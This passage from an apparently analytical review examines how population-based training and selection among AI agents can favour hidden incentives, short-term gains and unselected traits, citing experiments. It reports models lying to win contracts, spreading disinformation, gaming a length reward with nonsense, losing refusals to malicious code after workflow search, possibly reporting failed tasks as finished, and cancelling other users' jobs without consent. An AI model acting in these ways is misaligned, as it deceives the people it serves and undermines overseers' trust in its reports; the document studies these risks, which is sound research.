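*Evolution of robustness in digital organisms* (2004) found that the programs became more robust to mutation because their instructions evolved to depend less on each other, so a mutation in one did less damage to the others. This often slowed replication.

The number of traits that mutate also matters. For a smooth, bell-shaped peak, Harris gives the population's eventual growth per generation as

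λ = f × (2 / (2 + ν + √(ν² + 4ν)))^(d/2)

Here f is the height of the peak, d is the number of traits that mutate, and ν is the square of the ratio between the typical size of a mutation and the width of the peak. Suppose one peak is twice as high as another but a quarter as wide, and a typical mutation is 20 per cent of the narrow peak's width. The narrow peak scores higher than the broad one with one trait (1.81 to 0.98) but lower with ten (0.74 to 0.78). Neural networks have thousands to billions of weights, so random changes to all of them should strongly favour broad peaks unless the changes are very small.

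### Whether population-based training selects for robustness

Both the original PBT algorithm and the later version in *Multi-Objective Population Based Training* (2023) randomly change a copy's settings but not its weights. A copy therefore begins with exactly its parent's abilities, so the mechanism that favoured the slow organisms cannot operate at the moment of copying.

Changed settings could still have an indirect effect, because the copy then trains under them. If a new learning rate ruined 10 per cent of one agent's copies and 5 per cent of another's, the second agent would end each round with about 6 per cent more working copies. But under truncation selection, rising from the middle of the ranking into the top fifth doubles an agent's expected share of the next round, so a modest lead in score would easily outweigh the difference in tolerance. Even if selection did favour the more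 tolerant agent, it would be favouring steady learning under different settings, which needn't help the agent cope with damaged weights or a missing file.

Changing the weights at random doesn't guarantee robustness either. Lehman, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator*, compared three ways of training a simulated humanoid to walk:

- A genetic algorithm made small random changes to the weights and kept the best 5 per cent of 12,501 networks in each generation.
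- An evolution strategy made random changes about nine times as large, then moved the weights in the direction that raised the average score of all the changed versions.
- TRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, used gradient descent and made no random changes to the weights.

The researchers took ten networks of similar walking ability from each method and altered their weights at random. Networks from the evolution strategy kept significantly more of their performance than the others. Those from the genetic algorithm were the least robust, even when the changes were as small as those made during evolution.

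This fits the theory, since small mutations let a population stay on a narrow peak. Making the genetic algorithm's mutations larger didn't solve the problem, because too few mutants still walked well enough for evolution to continue. The evolution strategy succeeded because it scored a whole neighbourhood of networks. In one toy problem, though, the method centred its population on a point with the lowest possible score because the points around it scored highest. In a case like that, a developer who released only the central network would release one that fails.

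Some population methods for language models, including GENOME and PopuLoRA, make random changes to weights, so selection for tolerance of such changes is more plausible there than in ordinary PBT. The changes would still have to be large enough to ruin a substantial share of the copies. Harris considers random mutation a poor model for AI systems that design their own successors, because the changes would be directed and a successor might have little in common with its parent.

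It is also uncertain whether tolerance of changed weights brings other kinds of robustness. Lehman, Chen and colleagues suggest that it might help with noise in the environment, but they did not test this. The preprint by Lehman, Clune and colleagues describes one case where tolerance of genetic changes came with another kind of robustness. Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved two-wheeled robots to find a light, and many of the robots spun towards it instead of steering smoothly. Spinning survived many more genetic changes than the standard design did, and it also worked better despite differences between the robots' hardware. Developers can't count on the two coinciding, so those who want agents to handle missing files would do better to remove files during the scored tasks.

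## Experiments on populations of learning agents

Unlike the digital organisms and robots described above, PBT agents learn during their lives, so the outer loop can favour a habit that the inner loop trains them out of. In 2020, Krueger and colleagues tested whether this happens. Their main tests were simple enough that one can work out by hand what an agent ought to learn.

### Hidden incentives

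An agent has an incentive for a behaviour if the behaviour would raise its score. The incentive is hidden if the agent would not learn the behaviour more often than chance, even with unlimited training and a network of any size.

Suppose a developer scores a news recommender on how well it predicts which articles users will click. The recommender can score higher by learning what its users like, or by changing what they like to make them easier to predict. If it trains only on whether its latest prediction was right, the later effect on users' tastes never enters the training signal, so the incentive to change those tastes exists but is hidden.

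Krueger and colleagues call a change in an algorithm's inputs caused by its own behaviour "auto-induced distributional shift". Such shifts can be welcome, as when a working collision alarm reduces the number of collisions it has to predict. The team worried that a new training method could reveal a hidden incentive to cause these shifts, so that agents begin learning to cause them even though the developer has not changed the score.

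### A game against the agent's own past action

The central test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In this version, the agent's own previous action takes the place of the other player's move. The table gives the reward for each combination of previous and current action.

| Previous action | Defects now | Cooperates now |
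|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting gives the agent 1/2 more reward in the current round than cooperating, whatever it did in the previous round. But defecting also lowers its reward in the next round by 1, because each reward in the top row is 1 lower than the one below it. An agent that always cooperates therefore earns 0 per round, while one that always defects earns −1/2.

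In reinforcement learning, a discount factor between 0 and 1 sets how much the next round's reward counts compared with the present one. Cooperating lowers the present reward by 1/2 and raises the next round's by 1, so it increases the discounted total only if the discount factor is above 1/2. The researchers set it to 0, so an agent values only the present reward and should always defect.

Defection was the desired result, even though cooperation sounds like the better trait. An agent that cooperated here would be giving up present reward to influence its own future situation, which its training was supposed to rule out.

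Each agent had a single parameter, which set its probability of defecting. Agents almost never learned to cooperate without an outer loop, but often did with PBT. Cooperation was more common when populations were larger (the sizes tested were 10, 100 and 1,000) and when the intervals between rounds of copying were shorter.

Larger populations are more likely to include an unusually cooperative agent at the start. Given how the researchers drew the starting numbers, the most cooperative of 10 agents would initially cooperate about 82 per cent of the time, and the most cooperative of 1,000 about 96 per cent. Shorter intervals give the outer loop more chances to copy such agents before their own training makes them defect.

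A second test used prediction instead of a game. Agents predicted two random numbers, each averaging zero, so predicting zero for both was best in the current round. But predicting more than 0.5 for one of them made the other easier to predict in the next round by removing all its variation, while adding about 0.25 to the expected squared error in the current round. Ordinary training almost never produced agents that made this trade, while PBT with a large population often did.

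### Why PBT favoured cooperation

An agent that cooperates with a steady probability p earns an average reward of (p − 1)/2 per round, which is −0.1 if it cooperates 80 per cent of the time and −0.4 if it cooperates 20 per cent of the time. Copying high scorers therefore spreads cooperation (the positive covariance term in the Price equation), while each agent's own training reduces it (the negative training term). Whether cooperation rises or falls overall depends on which effect is larger.

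Krueger and colleagues propose two mechanisms that could link cooperation to a high score. One is that PBT, the outer loop, has a longer horizon than the inner loop. PBT ranked agents by their reward in the last round of each interval, and that reward depends on what the agent did in the round before. PBT can therefore reward an action for an effect that the inner loop does not take into account.

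To test this, the team replaced PBT with an outer loop that used reinforcement learning to maximise total reward over each interval. Agents again learned to cooperate, but only if the interval was longer than one round. This is good evidence that a longer horizon is enough to produce cooperation without copying agents.

But with PBT, cooperation appeared even when the interval was a single round. The second proposed mechanism is a correlation between an agent's present policy and its past action. An agent that cooperates now probably cooperated last time too, so it tends to be in the row of the table with higher rewards.

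In an example adapted from the paper, with five agents and no inner loop, all five cooperate until agent 1 switches to defecting. It earns 1/2, and PBT copies it over agent 2. In the next round agent 1 earns −1/2, while agent 2 earns 1/2 because its previous action was still cooperation. PBT then copies agent 2 over agent 1, which changes nothing because both defect. From then on both earn −1/2 and the three cooperators earn 0, so copies of the cooperators replace both defectors within a few rounds.

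In this simplified case, copying can preserve cooperation but can't start it in a population of defectors. A lone cooperator earns −1 in its first round, the lowest possible reward, so PBT replaces it before it can benefit from cooperating.

The control experiment for the correlation mechanism had no outer loop. It used Q-learning, in which an agent keeps a running estimate of the reward from each action and usually takes the action with the higher estimate. These agents also valued only immediate reward, but 10 of 30 mostly cooperated, and the cooperation persisted in runs of 50,000 rounds. When a cooperating agent tries defecting, it earns 1/2 at first and switches to defecting. It then earns −1/2 each time it defects again, which lowers its estimate for defecting until it switches back to cooperating.

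This result depended on how the agents were initialized. The researchers gave each agent one invented memory of a bad outcome from defecting and started it as if it had just cooperated. Without this setup, the agents always learned to defect. The experiment therefore shows that correlation can mislead a short-sighted learner, but it doesn't show that this is common.

### A simulated news recommender

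Krueger and colleagues then simulated a news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. Each recommender was a small network with 100 hidden units that learned to predict which article a user would choose. Whenever it showed a user an article at the top of the page, that type of user became slightly more interested in the article's topic. Users who liked the top article also became more likely to return.

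The researchers ran 20 trials with 20 recommenders each, with and without PBT. Every ten steps, PBT copied the weights of the most accurate recommenders over those of the least accurate. It did not change any settings, so any difference between the runs with and without PBT came from copying alone.

PBT raised accuracy faster. It also shifted users' interests faster and further, and changed the mix of users faster. After a few hundred steps, a single type of user usually dominated the site, with or without PBT.

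The simulation guaranteed some shift, so the important comparison is between recommenders of equal accuracy. The recommenders trained with PBT caused more shift than the others when accuracy was above 60 per cent, and less when it was below. The team's explanation is that only fairly strong recommenders can exploit the incentive that PBT reveals.

This comparison doesn't fully separate cause from effect. An accurate recommender shows users their favourite topics more often, which strengthens those interests, and stronger interests make users easier to predict. The pattern also depended on the settings. It held when the mix of users began roughly even and changed faster than their interests did.

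### Swapping agents between environments

The same paper proposes a remedy called context swapping. Each agent normally trains in its own copy of the environment. With swapping, the agents move to a different copy at every step, in a fixed rotation. If there are more agents than steps between rounds of selection, no agent returns to the same copy before the next round.

With swapping, an agent's cooperation in the game benefits whichever agent arrives next. An agent that cooperates with probability p, after a predecessor that cooperated with probability q, earns q − p/2 − 1/2 on average, so cooperating only lowers its own score. In Griffing's terms, swapping turns the benefit of cooperation from a direct effect into an associative one, so selecting individuals no longer favours cooperation.

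Swapping reduced cooperation to nearly the level of ordinary training, and it also worked in the prediction test. It was less effective in small populations with short intervals, where up to 20 per cent of actions were still cooperative. This may be because a small population soon consists largely of copies, so an agent often follows another with the same habits. That would bring back some of the effect of keeping relatives together.

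Context swapping failed in the news simulation. With PBT, it made no significant difference to how fast or how far users shifted, and without PBT it mainly slowed learning. The team attributed the failure to users developing different tastes in each copy of the site, which left a recommender that had adapted to one copy poorly suited to the next.

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) reran the simulation with 100 random seeds and found that swapping failed in a more complicated way. At first it reduced the drift in users' interests because it slowed learning. Later it made the recommenders more accurate, and users' interests then drifted further than they had without swapping. The paper also gives another reason for the failure. Agents eventually return to environments they have already influenced, so swapping weakens the incentive without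 removing it.

The paper's own remedy changes the score instead of the environment. PBT ranks each recommender by how well it would do if users' interests had stayed as they were at the start, so a recommender gains nothing in the ranking from having changed its users. This reduced the drift with no meaningful loss of accuracy and added less than 15 per cent to training time.

Some drift remained, though. Even a recommender that chose articles at random changed users' interests somewhat, because simulated users came to like whatever they saw, so PBT's incentive explains only part of the drift. Removing an incentive to influence users doesn't protect them if ordinary good service also changes them. The correction is also much easier in a simulation, where the researchers know every user's original interests.

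### PBT's preference for quick gains

In the game, PBT made agents more far-sighted than their own training did. Across a whole training run, however, PBT favors short-term progress, because it replaces agents that are currently behind even if they would have done better later.

Dalibard and Jaderberg (2021) showed in *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* that PBT can lower the learning rate too early. Good schedules usually keep the rate high for much of training, but lowering it immediately raises the score, so PBT tends to copy agents whose rate has dropped early. Those agents then have trouble moving on to better solutions.

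The researchers used populations of 50 to find learning-rate schedules for an image classifier, then trained new networks from scratch on each schedule. Networks trained on PBT's schedules averaged 71.7 per cent test accuracy, compared with 76.6 per cent for a hand-tuned schedule.

Their alternative, FIRE PBT, divides the agents into several groups. Agents in one group compete on their current scores, as usual. In the other groups, an agent ranks higher if its weights improve quickly when trained further under another group's settings. This assumes that, of two similar networks trained with similar settings, the one improving faster will perform better in the end. FIRE PBT's schedules reached 76.5 per cent.

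*Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training* (Doulazmi, Lehuger and colleagues, 2025) found the same short-term bias in simulated robots that learn to move. It compared PBT with a population of the same size that used random settings and no copying. The table gives typical scores over seven runs for the best of 32 agents.

| Task | PBT, 50 million steps | No copying, 50 million | PBT, 1 billion steps | No copying, 1 billion |
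|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 8,348 | 9,021 | 16,171 | 17,713 |
| Hopper | 2,542 | 2,437 | 2,519 | 2,498 |
| Ant | 6,820 | 6,858 | 7,900 | 9,050 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,914 | 4,906 | 5,143 | 5,503 |
| Walker2D | 3,822 | 3,309 | 3,870 | 7,005 |

At 50 million steps, PBT was ahead in three of the five tasks and close behind in a fourth, but at a billion steps it was behind in four. On Walker2D, PBT had hardly improved, while the population without copying had more than doubled its score.

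Early cuts to the learning rate were part of the problem. In one humanoid run, PBT lowered the rate too soon and the score stopped improving after 340 million steps. That task has poor solutions, such as running on one leg, and small changes to them lose so many points that agents need to explore a lot to find a better gait. But Doulazmi and colleagues also ran PBT with fixed settings, so that it could only copy weights, and on some tasks it still did worse than independent training because repeated copying had made the agents too similar.

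Results depended heavily on how often agents were copied. The original runs copied agents every million steps, and most versions that copied less often beat the population without copying. To address this, the team ran four groups that copied agents every 1, 10, 25 and 50 million steps respectively, and let strong agents move between groups. This setup scored highest on all five tasks, with 9,545 on Walker2D.

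These results fit with the game because PBT's horizon is roughly one interval, which is longer than the single round that the game-playing agents optimized for but far shorter than a run of a billion steps. PBT should therefore favour habits that pay off within an interval or so and discard those that take longer. An agent that is slowly learning to check its own work might rank low, and PBT could overwrite it before the checking improved its score. Longer intervals would protect such habits and would probably weaken the correlation effect, since each agent's own training would have more time to change it within an interval.

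### Selection on individual and group reward

The agents in the news simulation did not interact. When agents share an environment, the outer loop can score them individually or as a group, as in the robot colonies. *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior* (Wang, Hughes and colleagues, 2018) compared individual and group scoring for reinforcement learning agents.

Groups of five agents, drawn from a population of 50, played one of two games. In Cleanup, agents earned points by collecting apples, but the apples grew only if somebody left the orchard to clean a polluted water supply, which earned no points. In Harvest, apples grew back faster near other apples, so a group that picked everything quickly ended up with fewer in total. In both games, an agent could also give up 1 point to take 50 points away from another player.

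Some agents had a small second network that gave them extra reward based on how well all the players had recently done. For example, this network could reward an agent when others collected apples. The agents learned from their total reward, while the outer loop changed the second network by random mutation and copying. Agents played with either random partners or partners that had recently been about as cooperative as they were.

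| Partners | Extra reward network | What the outer loop scored it on | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | None | Not applicable | Poor: about 0 points per group in Cleanup and 400 in Harvest |
| Random | One per agent | The agent's own points | No better in Cleanup, moderately better in Harvest |
| Similar | None | Not applicable | Same as PBT alone |
| Similar | One per agent | The agent's own points | Very good |
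| Random | One shared by all five | The group's points | About as good |

PBT alone therefore produced groups that picked apples as fast as they could and barely cleaned. In Harvest, agents with individual reward networks also attacked each other more than agents with the best kind of shared network did. As with the robots, choosing agents by their own scores encouraged habits that harmed the group.

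The shared network changed this even though the outer loop still selected the rest of each agent by that agent's own points. Only the network, which determined what agents found rewarding, was selected by the group's result. In Cleanup, the evolved network seems simply to have made other agents' success rewarding. When a selector copies teams but each member learns from its own score, the two loops conflict. The shared network addresses this conflict because it lets the outer loop change the reward that the inner loop trains on.

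The experiment changed two things at once by giving all five players the same reward network and scoring that network on their joint result. The sharing may account for most of the benefit, because when all five players have the same network, each player's points are on average a fifth of the group's, and selecting on individual points should favour the same networks as selecting on the group's total. The agents also had perfect information about each other's rewards, which few real systems would have.

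Grouping similar agents achieved nothing without the extra reward, probably because ordinary training had made all the agents selfish and left no cooperators to group together. *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection* (Russell and Leung, 2026) supports this explanation with a mathematical analysis of learning agents, which shows that letting agents choose their partners can promote cooperation only if the agents in the population differ.

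Other kinds of variety may help too. *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026) finds that selfish, short-sighted learners can come to cooperate if their learning rates differ, but that imitation did not sustain cooperation. PBT varies learning rates and also copies agents, so it could help or hinder cooperation.

### Tests on language models

The hidden-incentive experiments used agents with one adjustable number or a small network, and nobody appears to have repeated them on large language models. Xu and colleagues, who applied PBT to models with billions of weights in 2026, measured only how well the models performed their tasks. Most of those tasks would also be unsuitable for finding hidden incentives, because they give a model little opportunity to make its later work easier. Solving one logic puzzle, for instance, has no obvious effect on the next.

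In the puzzle run, the learning rate rose early in training and fell later, instead of dropping from the start. This is an encouraging sign that the run avoided the short-term bias, and the stricter rules for replacing learners may have helped. But most of PBT's disadvantage in the robot simulations emerged between 50 and 1,000 rounds of selection, so a run with fewer rounds might not reveal it.

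Xu and colleagues also tested whether the gains came only from finding good settings. On a mixed set of reasoning tasks, they trained eight new models independently, using the final population's combined settings. These models did better than models trained with the original settings but worse than the PBT population. Copying trained weights therefore seems to have contributed to the gains, and copied weights can also carry hidden traits.

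*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) gives more direct evidence on selection between individuals and groups. It studied language models in a collective-risk game, in which players contribute to a common target and may lose what they kept if the group misses it. Selection that compared models only with others in the same group favoured Qwen3-235B, which contributed the least. At a risk level of 0.9, groups of models chosen this way reached the target in 47 per cent of games, compared with 76 per cent for groups chosen at random.

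In populations of at least seven or eight agents, selection favoured a different model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, when the risk was moderate or high. A slight advantage over one's neighbours matters less when they make up a smaller part of the competition. The winner also changed when selection was weak or when the researchers removed one of the candidates. The models did not learn between games, so the study tests only the outer loop.

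A test that combined both loops would be useful because developers may deliberately train language models to be short-sighted. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) showed that training agents on immediate reward and an overseer's approval of each step can prevent them from learning to cheat over several steps. If a developer then selected among such agents by their final results, the outer loop could reward the multi-step cheating that the inner loop was meant to prevent.

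## Experiments on language models that compete for approval

A language model can win approval by doing better work or by making its work sound better than it is. Several recent experiments had models compete for approval, usually from another model playing the customer or voter, and measured how often the competitors misled their judges. Most changed the models through training or self-editing, and few selected among agents, so together they provide less evidence about selection than their titles suggest.

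### Bidding for contracts

In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) had pairs of language models bid for 50 invented contracts. Each bidder had a private profile with its true skills, costs and speed. In one scenario, the client wants an online shop for at most $5,000 within 14 days. One bidder charges at least $3,500 but needs 21 days, while the other needs 10 days but charges at least $6,500. Neither can meet both demands, so each has a reason to lie. GPT-4o played both the client, which saw only what the bidders wrote, and an auditor, which compared their statements with the profiles and counted the lies.

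After a session, an agent reflected on the outcome and rewrote its own instructions, but its weights did not change. The table shows results before and after this update, both with instructions that didn't mention deception and with instructions that allowed it. The deception rate is the share of sessions in which the agent told at least one lie.

| Model | Win rate, not mentioned | Deception rate, not mentioned | Win rate, allowed | Deception rate, allowed |
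|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 0.08 → 0.44 | 0.88 → 0.94 | 0.12 → 0.56 | 0.94 → 0.98 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.04 → 0.20 | 0.84 → 0.92 | 0.04 → 0.24 | 0.92 → 0.94 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.02 → 0.32 | 0.88 → 0.92 | 0.00 → 0.30 | 0.94 → 0.96 |
| GPT-5 | 0.06 → 0.48 | 0.94 → 0.98 | 0.08 → 0.46 | 0.98 → 0.96 |
| Grok 4 | 0.10 → 0.40 | 0.86 → 0.90 | 0.10 → 0.42 | 0.90 → 0.90 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.04 → 0.36 | 0.90 → 0.96 | 0.06 → 0.46 | 0.94 → 0.98 |

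The paper's subtitle is "When Agents Evolve, Deception Wins", and the team calls deception an evolutionarily stable strategy, meaning one that rare alternatives cannot displace once nearly everyone uses it. Testing for stability would require adding a few honest bidders to a population of liars and copying the winners over many rounds. In this experiment, each agent updated its instructions once, and nobody copied or removed any agents. The covariance term of the Price equation is therefore zero, and the training term accounts for the whole change.

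The deception rate also had little room to rise, since at least 84 per cent of single-turn bids already contained a lie. When the instructions allowed deception, the average rate across the six models rose only from 94 to 95 per cent, while the average win rate rose about sixfold. GPT-5 won far more often even though its deception rate fell slightly. The share of turns that contained a lie rose from 67 to 76 per cent on average, so the agents lied more persistently after the update, but this doesn't show that the extra lies won them the contracts.

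The win rates are also hard to interpret. The "before" figures are identical to those from a separate test in which each bidder made a single proposal. In that test, the client chose neither bidder in more than four fifths of sessions, whereas one of the two always won in the multi-round debates. If the updated agents were tested in debates like those they learned from, much of the apparent improvement could come from the change of format, and a win rate of 0.46 would be slightly below the 0.5 expected by chance.

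Ying and colleagues also tried guiding the update. Using 10 scenarios and three of the models, they compared neutral reflection with advice to be honest, because lying would ruin the agent's reputation, and with advice to deceive, because winning mattered more than ethics. Gemini won every contract after the advice to be honest, and Kimi won 90 per cent after the advice to deceive.

However, advising agents to be honest did not make them honest. After this advice, Gemini and Kimi lied in about 40 per cent of their turns and told 5.3 to 5.4 distinct lies per session, compared with about 3.7 after neutral reflection. The team interprets the higher count as greater rhetorical effort, but the measure counts false claims. Because the agents lied in both conditions, the comparison can't show whether honest agents would have won.

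The best evidence that deception helps comes from testing each agent's new instructions in nine unfamiliar scenarios. Gemini and Qwen won all nine contracts after advice to deceive, while Qwen won about six after advice to be honest.

Using GPT-4o as both client and auditor seems to be a smaller problem. In a sample of 50 sessions, human experts agreed with its choice of winner 96 per cent of the time and mostly agreed about which turns contained lies.

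### A game with frequent lies and no selection

To tell whether selection increased lying, one needs to know how often models lie without it. In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues (2026) had 20 copies of GPT-5 mini play a strategy game for up to 40 turns. The players built up industry and armies while sharing an environment that collapsed if they used it up. They could also announce whom they planned to attack next.

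Even when the instructions did not permit lying, 44 per cent of announcements did not match the player's next action. The figure was 65 per cent when the instructions permitted lying. Players could knock each other out of the game, but they all ran on the same model and nobody copied the survivors, so a high rate of lying does not prove that selection caused it.

The study counted any mismatch between what a player announced and what it did as a lie, so some of these players may have changed their minds after seeing new information. Most mismatches were threats the player didn't carry out or attacks on a different target from the one announced. Only 0.4 to 2 per cent of announcements were promises of peace followed by an attack.

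### Training on the messages that won

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts that an audience would prefer. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two messages, and 20 simulated people with different personalities chose between them. The model was then trained on the message that the majority preferred. In a second version, it also learned to predict what each person thought of the messages.

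The table gives results for the second version. Each trained model competed against the same model before training, so a win rate of 50 per cent would mean no improvement. GPT-4o judged how often the messages were harmful.

| Task | Model | Win rate | Type of harm | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.28% | 2.60% |
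| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.78% | 5.53% |

The paper's most striking figure, a 188.6 per cent increase in disinformation, is Qwen's rise from 1.66 to 4.79 per cent, or about three more false posts in every hundred. In one example, a post reported 80 deaths in a bombing when the news article had said at least 78. The changes in sales were much smaller. Qwen's increase amounts to about four more misleading pitches across 1,024 test products, which could easily be chance.

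If models won over the audience by making misleading claims, larger gains should come with more harm. Qwen's social media posts fit this, but Llama's became more popular while disinformation fell. In the simpler version of the training, Qwen's misrepresentation in sales rose from 0.91 to 1.43 per cent although its win rate barely changed. El and Zou report a strong positive correlation between gains and harms in 8 of 10 cases, but each correlation is based on only three versions of a model, one untrained and two trained. Training another model on randomly chosen messages would show how much of the harm comes from fine-tuning itself.

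The audience's preferences at least partly matched those of real people. In 925 comparisons, human participants preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions to the untrained model's 56.2 per cent of the time.

This training is a form of best-of-n with n = 2, and the winning message becomes training data. Both messages come from the same model, so a misleading habit can spread only if the model sometimes produces it and learns from the winning examples.

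### Agents that rewrite their own code

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) came closer to selection among agents. The system starts with a single coding agent, a program that gives a fixed language model tools and instructions. In each of 80 rounds, the system picks a parent from an archive of agents, and the parent edits its own code to create a child. Agents with higher benchmark scores and fewer existing children are more likely to be picked. The archive keeps every child that can still edit code, however low its score.

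The best agent solved 50 per cent of a set of real software problems, up from 20 per cent for the first. Scores dropped twice along its line of descent. PBT might have overwritten an agent after such a drop, so the archive offers some protection against the short-term bias seen in the robot simulations. A version that always built on the latest agent did worse. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, that guides the search by a measure of a whole clade (an agent and its descendants).

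The evolved agent kept its advantage over the original under conditions that the selection had not tested. When the researchers replaced its language model with a newer one, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it solved 59.5 per cent of the problems, while the original agent solved 19 per cent with the same new model. It also did better than the original on a different coding benchmark.

Zhang and colleagues warn that repeated selection could amplify misalignment if the benchmark doesn't measure qualities such as safety. They monitored the agents' performance and code changes and found no harmful behaviour. This is some evidence against obvious sabotage, but such monitoring could miss a tendency to report failed tasks as finished.

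Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, measured a trait that played no part in selection. They used an automatic search to improve a coding agent's workflow, the sequence of steps in which it calls a fixed language model. After 20 rounds, they kept the workflow that wrote the best code. The agent then refused 5.6 per cent of requests to write malicious code, down from 36.3 per cent.

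The winning workflow wrote three solutions and picked one, sometimes a detailed harmful solution over a harmless one. If each attempt independently had a 36.3 per cent chance of being a refusal, and the agent refused only when all three attempts were refusals, its refusal rate would be 0.363³, or 4.8 per cent. Real attempts at the same request aren't independent, but this shows how a search for better code can remove most refusals without changing the model.

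This is a clear example of a correlated response, but it comes from one final workflow, and another search might have ended differently. Telling the agent to consider safety when picking a solution raised refusals to only 13.1 per cent.

Other agents in the study became less safe without any selection among agents. One coding agent kept notes on strategies that had worked, and after three rounds its refusal rate had fallen from 99.4 to 54.4 per cent. Telling it to treat the notes as reference material instead of rules raised the rate to 66.9 per cent.

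Shao and colleagues also simulated a customer-service agent that remembered its ratings. It behaved safely for about 50 rounds, then granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It came to associate refunds with good ratings, and its unsafe behaviour increased abruptly. If a developer had been copying the agents with the best ratings, that association could have spread through the population.

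### Evolution strategies and reward hacking

The way a population searches may also affect which tricks it finds. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, compared an evolution strategy with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning. At each step, the evolution strategy made 30 randomly altered copies of a model and moved the model towards the better ones. GRPO samples several answers to the same question and makes the better ones more likely.

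In one experiment, researchers trained a model with 7 billion weights to answer briefly. The reward depended only on how close an answer's length was to that of a short correct answer, so nonsense of the right length would get full marks. Models trained with GRPO sometimes produced such nonsense when the penalty for departing from the original model was small or absent. A larger penalty prevented this. Models trained with the evolution strategy, which had no such penalty, achieved similar or better scores without producing nonsense.

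Qiu and colleagues suggest that a hack is less useful to an evolution strategy because randomly altered copies of a hacking model will usually score badly. This resembles the earlier finding that evolution strategies produced walking robots that tolerated changes to their network weights. If the explanation is right, evolution strategies would give less protection against hacks that survive such changes, such as a general habit of flattery.

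The evidence also comes from only one model and one task, with four runs per setting. It applies only indirectly to PBT, which copies individual winners instead of averaging over a neighbourhood.

### When each user has their own agent

In the bidding experiment, one agent's success was the other's failure, but agents that work for different people can often help each other as well as compete. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single coordinator that served every user with teams in which each user had their own agent. The study used 77 scenarios and did not train or select any models.

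In one set of scenarios, between 4 and 16 researchers shared a computing budget that was too small for all their jobs. Teams of Claude Opus 5 agents achieved 30 per cent of the best possible value, compared with 64 per cent for a coordinator using the same model. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 12 and 32 per cent. Larger teams also had more idle members. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from two thirds in teams of four to a tenth in teams of sixteen, so a developer who tested only small teams would miss most of this problem.

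GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per session, while Opus 5 never did. Sessions with this interference usually achieved more total value than other sessions of the same scenario, so a developer who selected teams by their total output might favour agents that interfere with other users' jobs. In the animal and robot experiments, selecting groups discouraged harm because the harm lowered the group's score, so it can't be expected to discourage harm that raises the total.

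Many of the failures had little to do with motives. In tasks such as placing a group food order, one user's request was nearly always sent to the agent that placed the order, but it arrived in time in only 47 to 67 per cent of sessions. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed Opus 5 sessions with a rule that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages. With the rule, 73 per cent of the reruns succeeded, compared with 46 per cent without it. In a clinic scheduling task, better instructions raised the Opus 5 teams' success rate from 70.5 to 95.3 per cent, above the coordinator's 84.3 per cent. Before concluding that a model is uncooperative, a developer should check whether the messaging system or the instructions are at fault.

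### Whether repeated dealing favours honesty

The client in the bidding experiment never saw any finished work, so lying to win a contract could not hurt a bidder's chances of winning later ones. Bhandary and colleagues gave some players a record of how truthful their neighbours had been. With the record, players lied about as often overall but broke promises of peace less often. The environment collapsed in 13 per cent of games without the record and in none with it. Reputation seems to have discouraged the most harmful kind of lie, though the number of games was small.

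None of these experiments used reputation to decide which agents to copy. If they had, the length of the test could have affected the choice. Suppose a lying agent wins 60 per cent of its bids and an honest one wins 40 per cent. Each time the liar wins a contract, there is a 10 per cent chance that the client exposes the liar, after which nobody hires it again. After 10 bids, the liar will have won 4.6 contracts on average and the honest agent 4. After 30 bids, the liar's average is 8.4 and the honest agent's is 12. A developer who copied the most successful agents every 10 bids would therefore favour lying, but would favour honesty by waiting for 30.

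### How closely the experiments resemble model selection

The table ranks the designs by how closely they resemble selection among trained models, closest first. The collective-risk game described earlier would rank first because it selected among finished language models, but the trait it tracked, how much each model contributed, directly affected the score.

| Experiment | What competed | What happened to high scorers | Unselected traits examined |
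|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Versions of an agent's code | They were more likely to have children | Harmful behaviour, through monitoring |
| Shao and colleagues, workflow search | Workflows around one model | The researchers kept the best one | Refusal of harmful requests |
| Qiu and colleagues | Altered copies of one model's weights | The original model moved towards them | Nonsense answers |
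| El and Zou | Pairs of messages from one model | The winning messages became training data | Misleading and harmful content |
| Ying and colleagues | Two bidders, one of which revised its instructions | No copying | Lies to the client |
| Bhandary and colleagues; Paliskara and colleagues | Agents running on fixed models | No copying | False announcements; interference and invented claims |

The experiments with the most deception are near the bottom, and the two at the top did not test for it. The Darwin Gödel Machine's archive could help fill this gap because it records each agent's parent and score. Researchers could give every archived agent tasks it can't complete and count how often it reports success. Comparing those counts with the number of children each agent had would show whether selection favoured false reports. Comparing the counts of parents and their children would show whether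 the agents' own edits made false reports more common.

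## What happened when deployed models were chosen by user approval

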